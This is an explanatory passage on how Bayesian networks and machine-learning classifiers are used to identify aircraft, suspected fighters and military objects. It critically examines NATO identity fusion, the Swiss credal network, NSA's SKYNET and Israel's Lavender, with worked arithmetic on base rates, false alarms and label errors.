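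4. It checks whether any two sources contradict each other and shows conflicts to the operator.
5. It multiplies the likelihoods from all the sources, then applies a prior called the Force Mix Ratio, which is the expected share of each class in the area.
6. It weights a table of losses by the posterior probabilities and proposes the label with the lowest expected loss: friend, assumed friend, neutral, suspect, hostile or unknown.

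Steps 2 and 3 separate the sensor's performance from the habits of the people it observes. In the example, the 10% of civilian aircraft that did not reply might consist of 9% with no working transponder and about 1% with a working transponder that the equipment missed. If a unit replaces its equipment, it only has to change the figures in step 2. If it moves to a region where many light aircraft fly without transponders, it has to change those in step 3.

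Staff prepare different loss tables for the last step, covering peacetime, heightened tension and targets that enter a ship's self-defence zone. When headquarters raises the alert state, an aircraft's label can change from "suspect" to "hostile" even if the evidence is the same. An officer who sees only the label cannot tell whether the evidence or the policy has changed.

Several groups therefore supply the numbers. Engineers know, or should know, how the sensors perform. Intelligence staff estimate the mix of forces, and commanders' views on risk help set the losses. In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, a 2000 paper on an early prototype, Stroscher and Schneider warn that the system gives reasonable results only if its designers have built operational experience into it.

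They installed the prototype in a German air-defence control centre and ran it on simulated and live data. They found that live data behaved differently from what the specifications suggested and that the settings needed intensive testing. They also examined how much imprecise priors affect the result and called the effect "satisfactory" for known sensors that contribute something to identification. This seems inconsistent with the aircraft example, where changing the prior moved the answer from 37% to 93%, unless their sensors were much more informative. With a combined likelihood ratio of 10,000 instead of 57, priors of 1% and 20% would both give at least 99%. The imprecision would then do no harm, but an officer hardly needs the aid when the evidence is that strong.

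Neither paper reports how often the process gets an identity right. Bodenmüller says he cannot publish results without disclosing restricted information. He reports only that the output met military operators' expectations and followed doctrine, which is weak evidence of accuracy, like the officers' approval of the checkpoint tree.

### Networks that estimate threat

An enemy transport aircraft flying home is hostile but poses little immediate danger, so some designers estimate threat as well as identity. Most base the threat estimate on some combination of the object's capability, proximity and intent. Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report for the Australian defence department, considers capability and proximity fairly easy to assess from sensor readings, but calls intent "largely subjective" because it depends on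 the target's behaviour, where the encounter takes place and the political climate.

Many ships' combat systems use if-then rules to evaluate threats. Hammond objects that yes-or-no rules can produce wrong answers because the sensor data are uncertain. Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, give the same reason for building a Bayesian network for air defence. They reviewed the cues and algorithms that earlier researchers had suggested, built a network from them and tested it on a synthetic scenario. Such a scenario can show whether the threat value rises and falls sensibly as an aircraft turns towards or away from a defended site, but not whether real attackers behave as the scenario assumes.

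The most detailed published account comes from Switzerland, whose air force sets up no-fly zones around dams, nuclear power stations and the World Economic Forum in Davos. In *Credal networks for military identification problems*, Antonucci, Brühlmann and colleagues (2007) built a network to judge why a civil aircraft has entered such a zone. It distinguishes four kinds of intruder: a renegade who wants to crash into the protected site, a provocateur making a demonstration, a pilot who has strayed in, and an aircraft in technical trouble. Nine variables affect the answer, including height, speed, flight path, type of aircraft and the pilot's reactions to radio calls and interception.

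There were too few past intrusions to estimate the probabilities from, so a pool of Swiss Air Force experts supplied them. They assumed, for example, that a renegade would fly as fast as possible and would not use a balloon or a glider, and that an airliner would not stray in by mistake. The experts gave ranges because precise figures would have been hard to defend. The result is a "credal network", in effect a large set of Bayesian networks covering all the probabilities that fit the ranges.

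Experts could not practically give even probability ranges for the sensors, because each expert would have had to answer dozens of questions. One such question was how likely ground observers are to have medium reliability in judging a low-flying aircraft's type under dense cloud. Antonucci and colleagues instead asked the experts to rate each sensor's reliability as high, medium or low, and to say if they were unsure. The software converted the answers into ranges agreed in advance. It also used a chart of the mistakes each sensor was likely to make. For example, a television camera may mistake a light aircraft for a glider or a business jet but not for a helicopter.

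In the paper's test, a simulated provocateur flew a helicopter very low near a site in the Alps without sending an identification code. The network ruled out a renegade and a stray pilot but could not distinguish between a provocateur and an aircraft in trouble. With better height sensors, it classified the helicopter as a provocateur. Antonucci and colleagues considered this reasonable, but a caption in the same paper describes the simulated helicopter as having technical difficulties, which would make the final answer wrong. The test covered only one scenario, and the benchmark was again an expert's opinion.

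*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) describes a method that first estimates a target's type and then combines that type's threat level with the target's behaviour. The method's rules classify a military helicopter as hostile if it is attacking and non-hostile if it is not. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a helicopter flying towards a ship is attacking.

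In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions*, Burns, Collier and colleagues (2021) at the US Naval Postgraduate School divided the naval kill chain into 28 functions, from finding a contact to assessing the result of an attack, and devised criteria for matching AI methods to each. One of the cases that prompted the work was Iran Air 655, the airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down. The mapping can help a navy decide where to try a probabilistic method, but it does not measure how many airliners such a method would misidentify.

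### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a frigate and a patrol aircraft both report that the silent aircraft is off course. The patrol aircraft may only be repeating what it received from the frigate. If so, multiplying the odds by 6 a second time raises them to 18 to 1, and the probability from 75% to about 95%, past the 0.9 threshold, even though the second report adds no new information.

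NATO's process partly guards against counting the same report twice. Units can exchange the likelihoods from each source instead of their final conclusions. Bodenmüller points out that a unit that receives only a conclusion cannot tell what evidence it is based on. If the unit knows where each likelihood came from, it can discard repeats. The conflict check does not catch these repeats, because it flags sources that disagree, and two copies of one report agree perfectly.

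Dependence between different sensors is harder to remove. Stroscher and Schneider justify the multiplication by assuming that the reports are independent once the properties of the target are known. Fog that degrades two cameras at once breaks that assumption, as does the electrical fault in the example. The 2009 edition of NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process*, since replaced, has a chapter on "fusion options regarding dependencies", but someone still has to recognise a dependency before the system can allow for it.

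The prior can also be counted twice. Bodenmüller uses the output of an image-recognition program, which is a probability for each type of object, directly as a likelihood. But programs that learn from examples usually absorb the mix of objects in those examples. Suppose that 80% of the training images showed fighters. The program could then rate an image too blurred to reveal anything as "80% fighter". If the expected share of fighters in the area is also 80%, combining the two gives 94%, even though the image added no information. Designers who know about this problem can avoid it by balancing the training images or by dividing each probability by that type's share of the training images.

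A similar mistake can arise from the way staff collect a prior. Suppose intelligence officers investigated only silent aircraft and found that 5% were hostile. That 5% already includes the evidence of silence, so only the aircraft's course is new evidence, and the correct probability that it is hostile is 24% instead of 75%.

### Borrowed priors and missing hypotheses

A Force Mix Ratio describes one area at one time. If a battery crew brings a 20% prior from a war zone to a quiet border, where the true share is 1%, it will get 93% for an aircraft that should get 37%. The prior can also become outdated while the crew stays in place, for example after most of the enemy's aircraft have been destroyed or when airlines resume their flights. NATO's process raises an alert if the evidence strongly favours a class that the prior makes very unlikely, but not when the prior is wrongly high, because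 the evidence and the prior then agree.

A network also divides all its probability among the hypotheses on its list. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 aircraft in the example's sector are friendly military aircraft, replacing civilian ones, and that 90% of them fly silent and 90% fly outside the corridors. About 16 of them would then match the evidence, along with 28 or 29 hostile aircraft and 9 civilian ones. The probability that a matching aircraft is hostile would be 53%, but a network with only "hostile" and "civilian" as hypotheses would still give 75%.

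The Swiss network deliberately leaves out military aircraft and missiles. Its 2007 chart of civil aircraft types runs from balloons to airliners but has no entry for small drones, so the network would have to classify a drone over the dam as one of the other types. NATO's example list of aircraft types is better because it includes "other air target", but an engineer then has to decide how often an unspecified object would answer a query or fly fast.

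An expert can also rule out a listed hypothesis by giving it a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so no amount of evidence can raise that probability above zero. The Swiss experts used zeros for physical impossibilities, such as balloons at great heights. In the helicopter test, the highest possible probability of a renegade was also zero, presumably because the tables contain a zero. If that zero came from a judgement about how terrorists behave, the network could never correct it, and an attacker who learned of it would know how to approach without being identified as a renegade.

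### Precise answers from vague estimates

An officer who believes only that between 1% and 20% of aircraft are hostile should conclude that the probability that the silent aircraft is hostile is between 37% and 93%. An ordinary Bayesian network uses a single prior and gives a single answer, such as 75%. The screen shows the same answer whether the prior came from ten years of records or from a guess.

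Some inputs are precise only because the format requires a precise number. One kind of ground-surveillance radar reports what sort of object it has detected, sometimes with a probability. Bodenmüller's system divides the remaining probability equally among the other categories. If the radar gives 70% for a wheeled vehicle and there are six other categories, each receives 5%. This treats a helicopter and a tracked vehicle as equally plausible alternatives to a wheeled vehicle. When the radar sends no probability, designers choose one from experience or analysis.

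The Swiss network reduces this problem by reporting ranges, which show how uncertain a probability is. Suppose that two identical sensors are each right at least 90% of the time, and that the two possible answers start out equally likely. If both sensors report "yes", the probability of "yes" is between 98.8% and 100%. If they disagree, the range is 0% to 100%. An ordinary network would report 50%, the same as for a coin toss, even though the officer knows the odds of a coin toss and has no idea which sensor to believe. But a range of 0% to 100% doesn't help him decide, and he may be short of time.

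Hammond instead uses an evidential network, with software that Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues had developed in *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment* for threats in the air. This method lets an analyst leave some belief uncommitted, for example by assigning 60% to "hostile" and leaving the other 40% undecided between hostile and civilian. Hammond thinks that this produces more realistic priorities, though the mathematics is much more complicated. But the last stage of his procedure turns the beliefs back into ordinary probabilities, and the standard formula for this splits the undecided part equally. The officer would see "80% hostile", with no sign that 40% had been undecided.

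### Does the network correct human judgement?

Psychologists have found that people who combine probabilities in their heads make two opposite mistakes. One is to neglect base rates. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a city where 85% of the taxis were green and 15% blue. A witness who was right 80% of the time identified the taxi in an accident as blue. The correct probability that it was blue is 41%, but the typical answer was 80%, as if both colours were equally common. An air-defence officer who reasoned this way would ignore the 5% prior and put the silent aircraft at about 98%.

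The other mistake is revising too little. The psychologist Ward Edwards described experiments with two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, returning each one to the bag, and 8 of them are red. The probability that the bag is the mostly red one is 97%, but people typically answer between 70% and 80%.

Edwards suspected that people judge single pieces of evidence fairly well but make mistakes when combining them. In the 1960s he proposed that people estimate the likelihood ratios and a computer multiply them. When he and his colleagues tried this on an imaginary military crisis, the system reached more extreme odds than people did unaided, as would be expected if it corrected their tendency to revise their odds too little. But because the crisis was imaginary, nobody could check whether the more extreme odds were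 also more accurate.

A network does the arithmetic correctly and always uses the prior it is given. Whether the answer improves depends on the numbers the same people enter, and if they make the same mistakes as before, those mistakes now have a computer's authority behind them. Suppose the officer's caution also affects his estimates of single facts, and he gives silence a ratio of about 3 and being off course about 2.5. The network will then give 28% instead of 75%. If he instead neglects base rates and enters a prior of 50% because the aircraft "could be either", it will give 98%.

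The Swiss test came close to the second case. Antonucci and colleagues assumed that all four kinds of intruder were equally likely in advance, so the prior for a suicide attacker was 25%. The zero for a renegade made that prior irrelevant in that scenario. Equal priors are convenient for testing software, but they would be absurd as a description of the aircraft that wander into Swiss no-fly zones. The same paper also shows how easily people reverse a conditional probability. The question in its text is about the chance of the true state given the sensor's report, but the network's arrows require the chance of the report given the true state. This is probably a slip of notation, but an expert who answered the question as written would supply the wrong numbers.

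Better interviewing can reduce such errors. In *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks*, Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues developed a systematic method for obtaining the tables from experts. Their networks distinguish attacks on industrial control systems from technical failures, and the officer with the silent aircraft has much the same problem. But interviewing cannot replace missing experience, and few experts have watched enough hostile aircraft to know whether 70% or 95% of them stay silent.

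Armed forces can measure the civilian half of the table. Air traffic records cover very large numbers of civilian flights and could show how many were silent, how many were off course and how many were both. Suppose 5% were both, as in the example with the common fault. The probability that a hostile aircraft would be both cannot exceed 100%, so the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. With a 5% prior, the probability that the silent aircraft is hostile then cannot exceed about 51%, whatever the experts believe about how attackers fly.

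## How do classifiers score people as suspected fighters, and how many are wrongly flagged?

The experts behind the Swiss network had to state in numbers how a suicide pilot would behave. A machine-learning classifier does not need experts to supply those numbers, but it does need records of people already labelled. Known fighters are rare among the millions of people whose phone records an intelligence agency may hold. The best documented attempt to use such a classifier is an American search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan, which used a random forest.

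### How a random forest works

A random forest is a classifier made of many decision trees that vote. Suppose an agency has the records of 100,000 phones, six of which belong to known couriers. For each phone it has computed 80 features, meaning measurable characteristics such as the number of calls received per day. The program then does the following:

1. It draws phones at random from the records, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original set. Some phones appear more than once, and about 37% do not appear at all.
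2. It grows a tree on that sample. At each branch it picks a few features at random, typically about nine out of 80, and finds the question about one of them that best separates couriers from everyone else, such as "did the phone connect to more than 40 masts this week?"
3. It goes on splitting until each branch holds only one kind of phone, or too few phones to split.
4. It repeats all this with new random draws until it has several hundred trees.
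5. To score a new phone, it runs the phone through every tree. The score is the share of trees that vote "courier".
6. It flags the phones whose scores are above a threshold.

Each tree is trained on different phones and features, so the trees make different chance mistakes, and voting cancels many of them. Voting does not help with a mistake that all the trees share. With six couriers to train on, each tree's sample typically includes only about four of them. If all six happened to live in the same town, most trees would probably use that town to identify couriers.

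The score also differs from the probability that a phone belongs to a courier. If 300 of 500 trees vote "courier", the score is 0.6, but that probability may be tiny. In this example, couriers' phones make up 6 in every 100,000 phones in the training data. If 100 of the country's 55 million phones belong to couriers, such phones are about 33 times rarer in the country than in the training data.

### Searching Pakistan's phone records

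The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Its *SKYNET* (2012) is a set of secret slides about finding the couriers of al-Qaeda's senior leaders, which The Intercept (2015) published from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The analysts used metadata, which records when a phone made or received a call, with which number and through which mast, but not what anyone said. They scanned about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The number of selectors is not the number of people, since one person may use several SIM cards and a family may share one.

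The analysts wanted to find "different people using phones in similar ways" without tracing calls outward from known suspects. They computed 80 features for each selector. The couriers connected to more masts than typical Pakistanis, which meant they travelled more. A companion deck, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), lists other behaviour that interested the agency: low use, incoming calls only, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, switching the phone off, visits to airports and overnight trips. One query searched for people who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month. Lorry drivers and traders make such trips too, and someone short of money may take calls without making any if only the caller pays.

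The analysts had seven selectors belonging to known couriers to use as positive examples. They trained the classifier on six, checked how highly it scored the seventh, and repeated this until each had been held out once. They used a random sample of 100,000 other Pakistani selectors to stand in for the innocent population.

Their first method compared each phone with the average courier. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, it falsely flagged 20% of the other phones, or 43% if it used only features of outgoing traffic. At the same miss rate, the random forest falsely flagged 0.18%, which is about 180 phones in a sample of 100,000.

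### From 0.18% to 99,000 people

A false positive rate of 0.18% across a population of 55 million would produce about 99,000 false flags. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. If there were 100, the classifier would find 50 of them at its 50% miss rate, and about 1 flag in 2,000 would be right.

The slides also include a much lower false alarm rate, 0.008%. The analysts searched a database of intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in the matching reports, kept those with "interesting" travel patterns, and added them to the training examples. The lower rate would mean about 4,400 false flags across 55 million selectors.

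| Couriers among 55 million selectors | Couriers found | Correct flags at a 0.18% false alarm rate | Correct flags at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | about 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 880 |
| 100 | 50 | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 90 |
| 1,000 | 500 | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 10 |

With 100 couriers, half the flags would be right only if the classifier raised no more than 50 false alarms among 55 million selectors, or fewer than one in a million. A test on 100,000 phones could not confirm such a rate, because at that rate it would probably produce no false alarms.

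The analysts ranked all 55 million selectors and looked at the top of the list. The slides do not show that the agency flagged anyone at these thresholds. The figure of 99,000 is extrapolated from a test, and it would be a count of real people only if the agency had acted on every score above that threshold.

### A test with seven couriers

With only seven courier selectors, half is three or four. A classifier that finds three of the seven could easily have a true detection rate anywhere between 10% and 80%. The slides do not make clear how many people the seven selectors represent. Some may belong to one person who swapped SIM cards. In that case, holding out one of that person's selectors while training on another would test whether the forest can identify someone whose data it was trained on.

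The seven known couriers were also not a random sample, because they were the ones the agency had identified. Others may have been more careful or used phones differently.

Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reported that Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the assessment of the method worthless if the agency had trained and tested it on the same records. The analysts avoided this for the couriers by leaving each one out of the training data when testing on it. It is less clear whether they also kept training and test data separate for the innocent phones. If the forest had been trained on the same 100,000 selectors used to measure false alarms, the false alarm rate for the rest of the 55 million would be higher than the measured rate. Ball also told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm, but he criticized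 the training data as too scarce and unrepresentative and the validation as inadequate, which seems right.

The 0.008% figure is also imprecise because it represents only eight phones out of 100,000. Chance alone could have halved or doubled it. By another of the agency's measures, the extra training data made the forest slightly worse. This measure, the average of one divided by each held-out courier's rank, fell from about 1/10 to 1/14.

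The analysts' best evidence came from the full population. Of the 500 highest-scoring selectors, 21 were "tasked", meaning already under surveillance, whereas NSA expected 0.64 in a random 500. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and it does suggest that the scores were far from random. But the agency monitored phones for many reasons, and The Intercept found that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The extra training examples came from intelligence reports, so many of those phones were probably tasked as well. If the analysts left them in the 55 million, the forest would have ranked them highly because it had trained on them.

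The other 479 selectors in the top 500 were not under surveillance. The slides present some of them as discoveries, but each could equally be a false alarm. Someone would have had to investigate them to find out which were which.

### The journalist at the top of the list

The highest-scoring selector that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau. The slide about him labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also an employee of Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied being a member of either group. He was one of the few journalists who had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received recordings from al-Qaeda. In response to the leak, the Committee to Protect Journalists objected that the agency's evidence appeared to reflect a reporter's normal contact with his sources (CPJ, 2015).

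In a sense, the classifier worked as intended. Its designers wanted to find people who travelled and used phones as couriers do, and a journalist who meets al-Qaeda's leaders may well do so. The mistake was to treat similar travel as evidence of membership of al-Qaeda. More training on travel patterns would not fix this if journalists and couriers really do travel alike.

The slide gives Zaidan a number in a US watch list, so officials had apparently labelled him a suspect before SKYNET scored him. An analyst who saw the high score next to that label might take each as confirming the other. But the same meetings could have led to both, and the analyst would then be counting the same evidence twice.

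### Did SKYNET's scores lead to killings?

In 2016 several outlets reported a much more serious charge. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) said that the method might have mislabelled thousands of Pakistanis. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeated the stronger claim that most of the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by drones since 2004, whom the US government had classed as extremists, may have been innocent.

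The claim that these scores led to strikes is an inference. The best support for it is former NSA director Michael Hayden's 2014 remark that "we kill people based on metadata." Leaked documents also show that metadata helped to identify and locate drone targets. But metadata has many uses besides classifying people as couriers. Following one suspect's phone, for example, is very different from ranking 55 million phones.

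Several things count against the claim. The death count begins in 2004, eight years before the slides described their results as preliminary, so many of those people died before this experiment. Popular Science observed that the government evidently did not treat every match as a threat, since 99,000 false flags would be about 25 times the number of people killed. The companion deck includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the travel reports. An outside security researcher told SC Magazine that he would expect analysts to make the final decision, "or at least I would hope so".

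Zaidan sued the US government, arguing that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed. A federal court rejected his claim in 2018 because he had shown no plausible connection between the SKYNET list and the kill list. His complaint did not identify anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked. The court let a fellow journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue because he had survived five bombings in Syria, but an appeal court dismissed his case too (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*). The rulings settled whether the men could sue but did not establish how the agency used its scores.

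The published evidence therefore supports the criticism of the test but not the claim of thousands of deaths. It does not rule out that a high score contributed to some strikes, because an analyst who had to pick a few hundred names from 55 million could have started with the classifier's list.

### Lavender, as Israeli officers described it

Reports on Israel's Lavender system link scores to attacks much more closely. Abraham (2024) investigated the system for the magazine +972 and Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to estimate how likely each was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Fortune (2024) reports that the scores ran from 1 to 100. The officers said that, at its peak, the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected fighters.

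Lavender reportedly learned the characteristics of known fighters and then searched the general population for people who shared them. Abraham lists some likely features, taken from a book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing address often. The type of model is not public, so it is unclear whether Lavender is a random forest. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) caution in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that it is often hard to pinpoint which technologies such systems contain, or what part they play in a particular attack.

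Two other systems reportedly worked alongside Lavender. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings and other structures to bomb, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a person marked by Lavender came home, often to his family, according to The Conversation. Under the rules the officers described, a low-ranking suspect's house could be bombed even if civilians were expected to die.

The officers described errors at nearly every stage of the process. One who had worked with the data scientists said the scientists used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training examples. The system also flagged police officers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people whose phone had once belonged to a militant. The number of people flagged kept changing with the army's definition of an operative, and a broader definition added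 more civil defence workers and police officers.

About two weeks into the war, Abraham reports, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the flagged people by hand and found that Lavender was about 90% accurate. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, because the military wings have no women. SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes another as saying "we didn’t go through them one by one".

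One person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 37,000 hours at an hour each. Because the 20-second check is whether the target is male, it would catch a phone that a militant had passed to his wife. It would miss almost all the other reported errors, such as flagging police officers or people who share a militant's name, because most of those people are also men. The officers themselves called this kind of approval a "rubber stamp", according to a summary by Longreads (2024).

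### What the Israeli military denied

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this. In a response to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine every target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and the military's own restrictions. A few days later, a military spokesman publicly defended the software (UPI, 2024).

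Some of the disagreement may be about words. The military can truthfully say that a database does not authorise attacks, even if it stores a score next to each name. But the accounts also conflict on whether Lavender predicts membership, and on what happened between the score and the strike. The directives on what analysts must do and the officers' descriptions of what they and their colleagues did could both be accurate if staff did not follow the directives, or if practice differed between units and between weeks of the war. The 20 seconds is one officer's estimate for his own work at an early stage, so the average across all targets may have been different.

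Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale, and that the IDF attributes the pace to staff who work day and night. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence points to a use of AI for speed more than accuracy. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would do much to settle the matter. If a tenth of the names were wrong, a rejection rate near zero would be strong evidence that analysts did not examine them independently.

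### Ten per cent of what?

The reported error rate of 10% could describe several different quantities. Suppose that Lavender scored 500,000 men, of whom 40,000 were fighters, and flagged 37,000. The first two figures are invented. The table shows how many of the people flagged would be non-fighters under each reading.

| What "10% error" might mean | Non-fighters among the 37,000 flagged |
|---|---|
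| 10% of the people flagged are not fighters | 3,700 |
| The system misses 10% of the fighters | 1,000 |
| The system misclassifies 10% of all the men it scores | 23,500 |
| The system flags 10% of the non-fighters | Impossible, as this alone would produce 46,000 flags |

In the third row, the system wrongly flags 23,500 people and misses 26,500 fighters, a total of 50,000 mistakes. It would be "90% accurate", yet almost two thirds of the people on its list would be non-fighters.

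The first reading fits the officers' account best, because they described checking people whom Lavender had already flagged. Abraham reads it this way too. As quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that the army knew in advance that 10% of those marked for killing "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all". On this reading, the figure is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged (one minus precision), which would be 3,700 of the 37,000 names. It does not measure how many fighters the system missed.

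The error rate depends on how the staff decided which flags were correct, as well as on the denominator. According to Abraham, they checked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas. Hamas also governed Gaza, so an affiliated person might be a clerk or a policeman. If the staff used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted the flagging of a civil defence worker as correct. Suppose that one in ten of the flags they accepted was wrong in this way. Then 3,330 more of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly flagged, and the true error rate would be 19%.

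The checkers may also have consulted the same intercepts and phone records that produced the score. If a file wrongly assigned a militant's phone to his brother, the software and the checker would both have made the same mistake. A useful check needs evidence the system did not use and people who do not know the score. It is not known whether the Israeli check had either.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. If the staff had examined 300 names chosen at random and found 30 wrong, the error rate for the whole list would probably lie between about 7% and 14%. But that estimate would apply only to the score threshold used at the time. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 names with 2,000 errors, and the army then lowered the threshold to add 17,000 more names. The new names have lower scores, so a larger share of them would probably be wrong. If 40% of them were wrong, the full list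 would contain 8,800 errors, a rate of 24% rather than the 10% officers were still quoting.

Even on one fixed list, the 10% error rate is an average, and people near the bottom are less likely to be fighters than those at the top. Under the earlier formula, treating a wrong attack as nine times as bad as a missed threat required 90% certainty. The list meets that standard on average, but an officer who attacks everyone on it will attack many people who individually fall below the standard. The officer who defended Lavender to Abraham argued that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target" and that the army had to live with the margin of error. His argument has some force for an army under attack, but only if somebody knows how large the margin is.

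The 10% also doesn't include mistakes in locating the right person. One of Abraham's sources said that Gazans constantly lost their phones during the war or gave them to relatives and friends, so officers could not fully rely on the match between a number and a name. If 90% of the names belonged to fighters, the phone that "Where's Daddy?" tracked was in the right person's hands 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, about 81% of the alerts would concern a fighter who was really there.

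### Guilt by association

Both programmes treated contact with suspects as evidence. The SKYNET researchers avoided using such contact in their courier experiment, but one question in the companion deck is which travellers are "one or two hops" from other suspects or from phones already under surveillance. A hop is one direct contact. If everyone has 50 contacts and no contacts overlap, one suspect has 50 people within one hop and 2,500 within two. In practice many contacts overlap, but a hundred suspects could still have tens of thousands of people within two hops.

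A contact is weaker evidence the more common it is among people who are not fighters. Suppose that 95% of the fighters in the invented population, and 40% of the other men, have a known Hamas member in one of their chat groups. The 40% figure could be plausible in a place where Hamas ran the ministries and the police. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4. Having such a contact raises a man's chance of being a fighter from 8% to 17%, so about five out of six men with such a contact would still be non-fighters.

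Pieces of evidence based on a person's associations also depend on one another. A militant's brother probably shares his chat groups, his address and sometimes his phone, so a program could count one family relationship as three separate suspicious facts. Random forests do not assume that features are independent, so they can in principle learn to discount such combinations, but only if the training data includes enough correctly labelled examples of such relatives.

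War also changes what the other reported features indicate. Moving house repeatedly may be unusual in peacetime, but bombing and evacuation orders forced most people in Gaza to do it. A model that had learned before the war to associate moving with militancy would then give ordinary families higher scores because they had been displaced.

### Wrong labels and feedback

A random forest can tolerate a few random labelling errors, because the mislabelled people have little in common and the trees that learn from them are mostly outvoted. Labelling civil defence workers as "operatives" in the training set does more damage because these workers behave alike. They work shifts, call the same control rooms and drive to places that have just been bombed. Most trees can therefore learn to flag people who behave this way, and adding more trees will not fix the error. If the test data use the same labels,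 every flagged civil defence worker will also count as a correct detection.

The share of wrong labels can grow if an agency uses its flags as new training examples. Suppose it starts with 1,000 people labelled as fighters, 100 of whom are actually civil defence workers. The classifier flags 2,000 more, of whom 400 are not fighters. If staff record all 2,000 as fighters because the system flagged them, 500 of the 3,000 labels are now wrong, up from 10% to 17%. Anyone who checked the flags against the agency's records would still count all 2,000 as correct.

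SKYNET had some features of such a loop. The analysts took new training examples from the agency's own reports and kept those whose travel looked "interesting", which was the pattern the classifier was supposed to test. They judged the results partly by how many high-scoring phones the agency was already watching. The companion deck also tells analysts to study a suspect's contacts and meeting places and then "repeat procedure with resulting selectors", so each round starts from people who came under suspicion in the last one. An analyst could break the loop by examining each result sceptically, but one who only checked for further links to suspects would nearly always find some.

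There is no comparable evidence on whether Lavender's developers retrained it on people it had flagged. Qalyoen (2026), in a student thesis on the system, *The Influence of AI Systems on Military Decision-Making*, notes that its training data and internal design are not public. The danger is greater when a flag leads to a strike. Surveillance may eventually show that a wrongly flagged person is harmless, and an honest analyst can then correct the label. But if a strike kills him and the army records him as a fighter because of his score, nobody may ever collect the evidence needed to correct it.

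The agency also rarely investigates people it does not flag, so a fighter who behaves unlike the known ones stays in the data as a civilian, and the next version of the classifier is trained to treat his behaviour as harmless. Checking a random sample of unflagged people would reveal some of these mistakes, but the sample would have to be large because fighters are so rare. In the SKYNET example, with 100 couriers among 55 million phones, investigators would have to check about 550,000 randomly chosen phones, on average, to find one courier.

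## How do classifiers find military objects in images, and why do they fail outside their test conditions?

Finding tanks with a classifier is easier than finding couriers, because people largely agree on what a tank is, armies have plenty of pictures of tanks, and an analyst can check a detection by looking at the image. But the classifier is trained on pictures of particular places, seasons and conditions, and it may fail if those in the next war are quite different.

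### How an object detector works

An object detector is a classifier that locates objects in an image as well as naming them. Building and using one involves these steps:

1. People draw a box around every object of interest in thousands of images and label each box "tank", "lorry" and so on.
2. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, takes in the pixels of an image. It puts out many candidate boxes, each with a score for every class.
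3. The training software compares these boxes with the human ones and calculates a penalty for wrong labels, badly placed boxes, missed objects and false alarms.
4. It adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to more images, and repeats this many times.
5. In use, the network processes new images in the same way. The software removes near-duplicate boxes and displays those with a confidence above a threshold.

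Step 1 takes a lot of work. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the US programme Project Maven.

The confidence often comes from a formula called softmax, as Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, explain. It turns the scores into numbers that add up to 100%:

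confidence in a class = e^(score for that class) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

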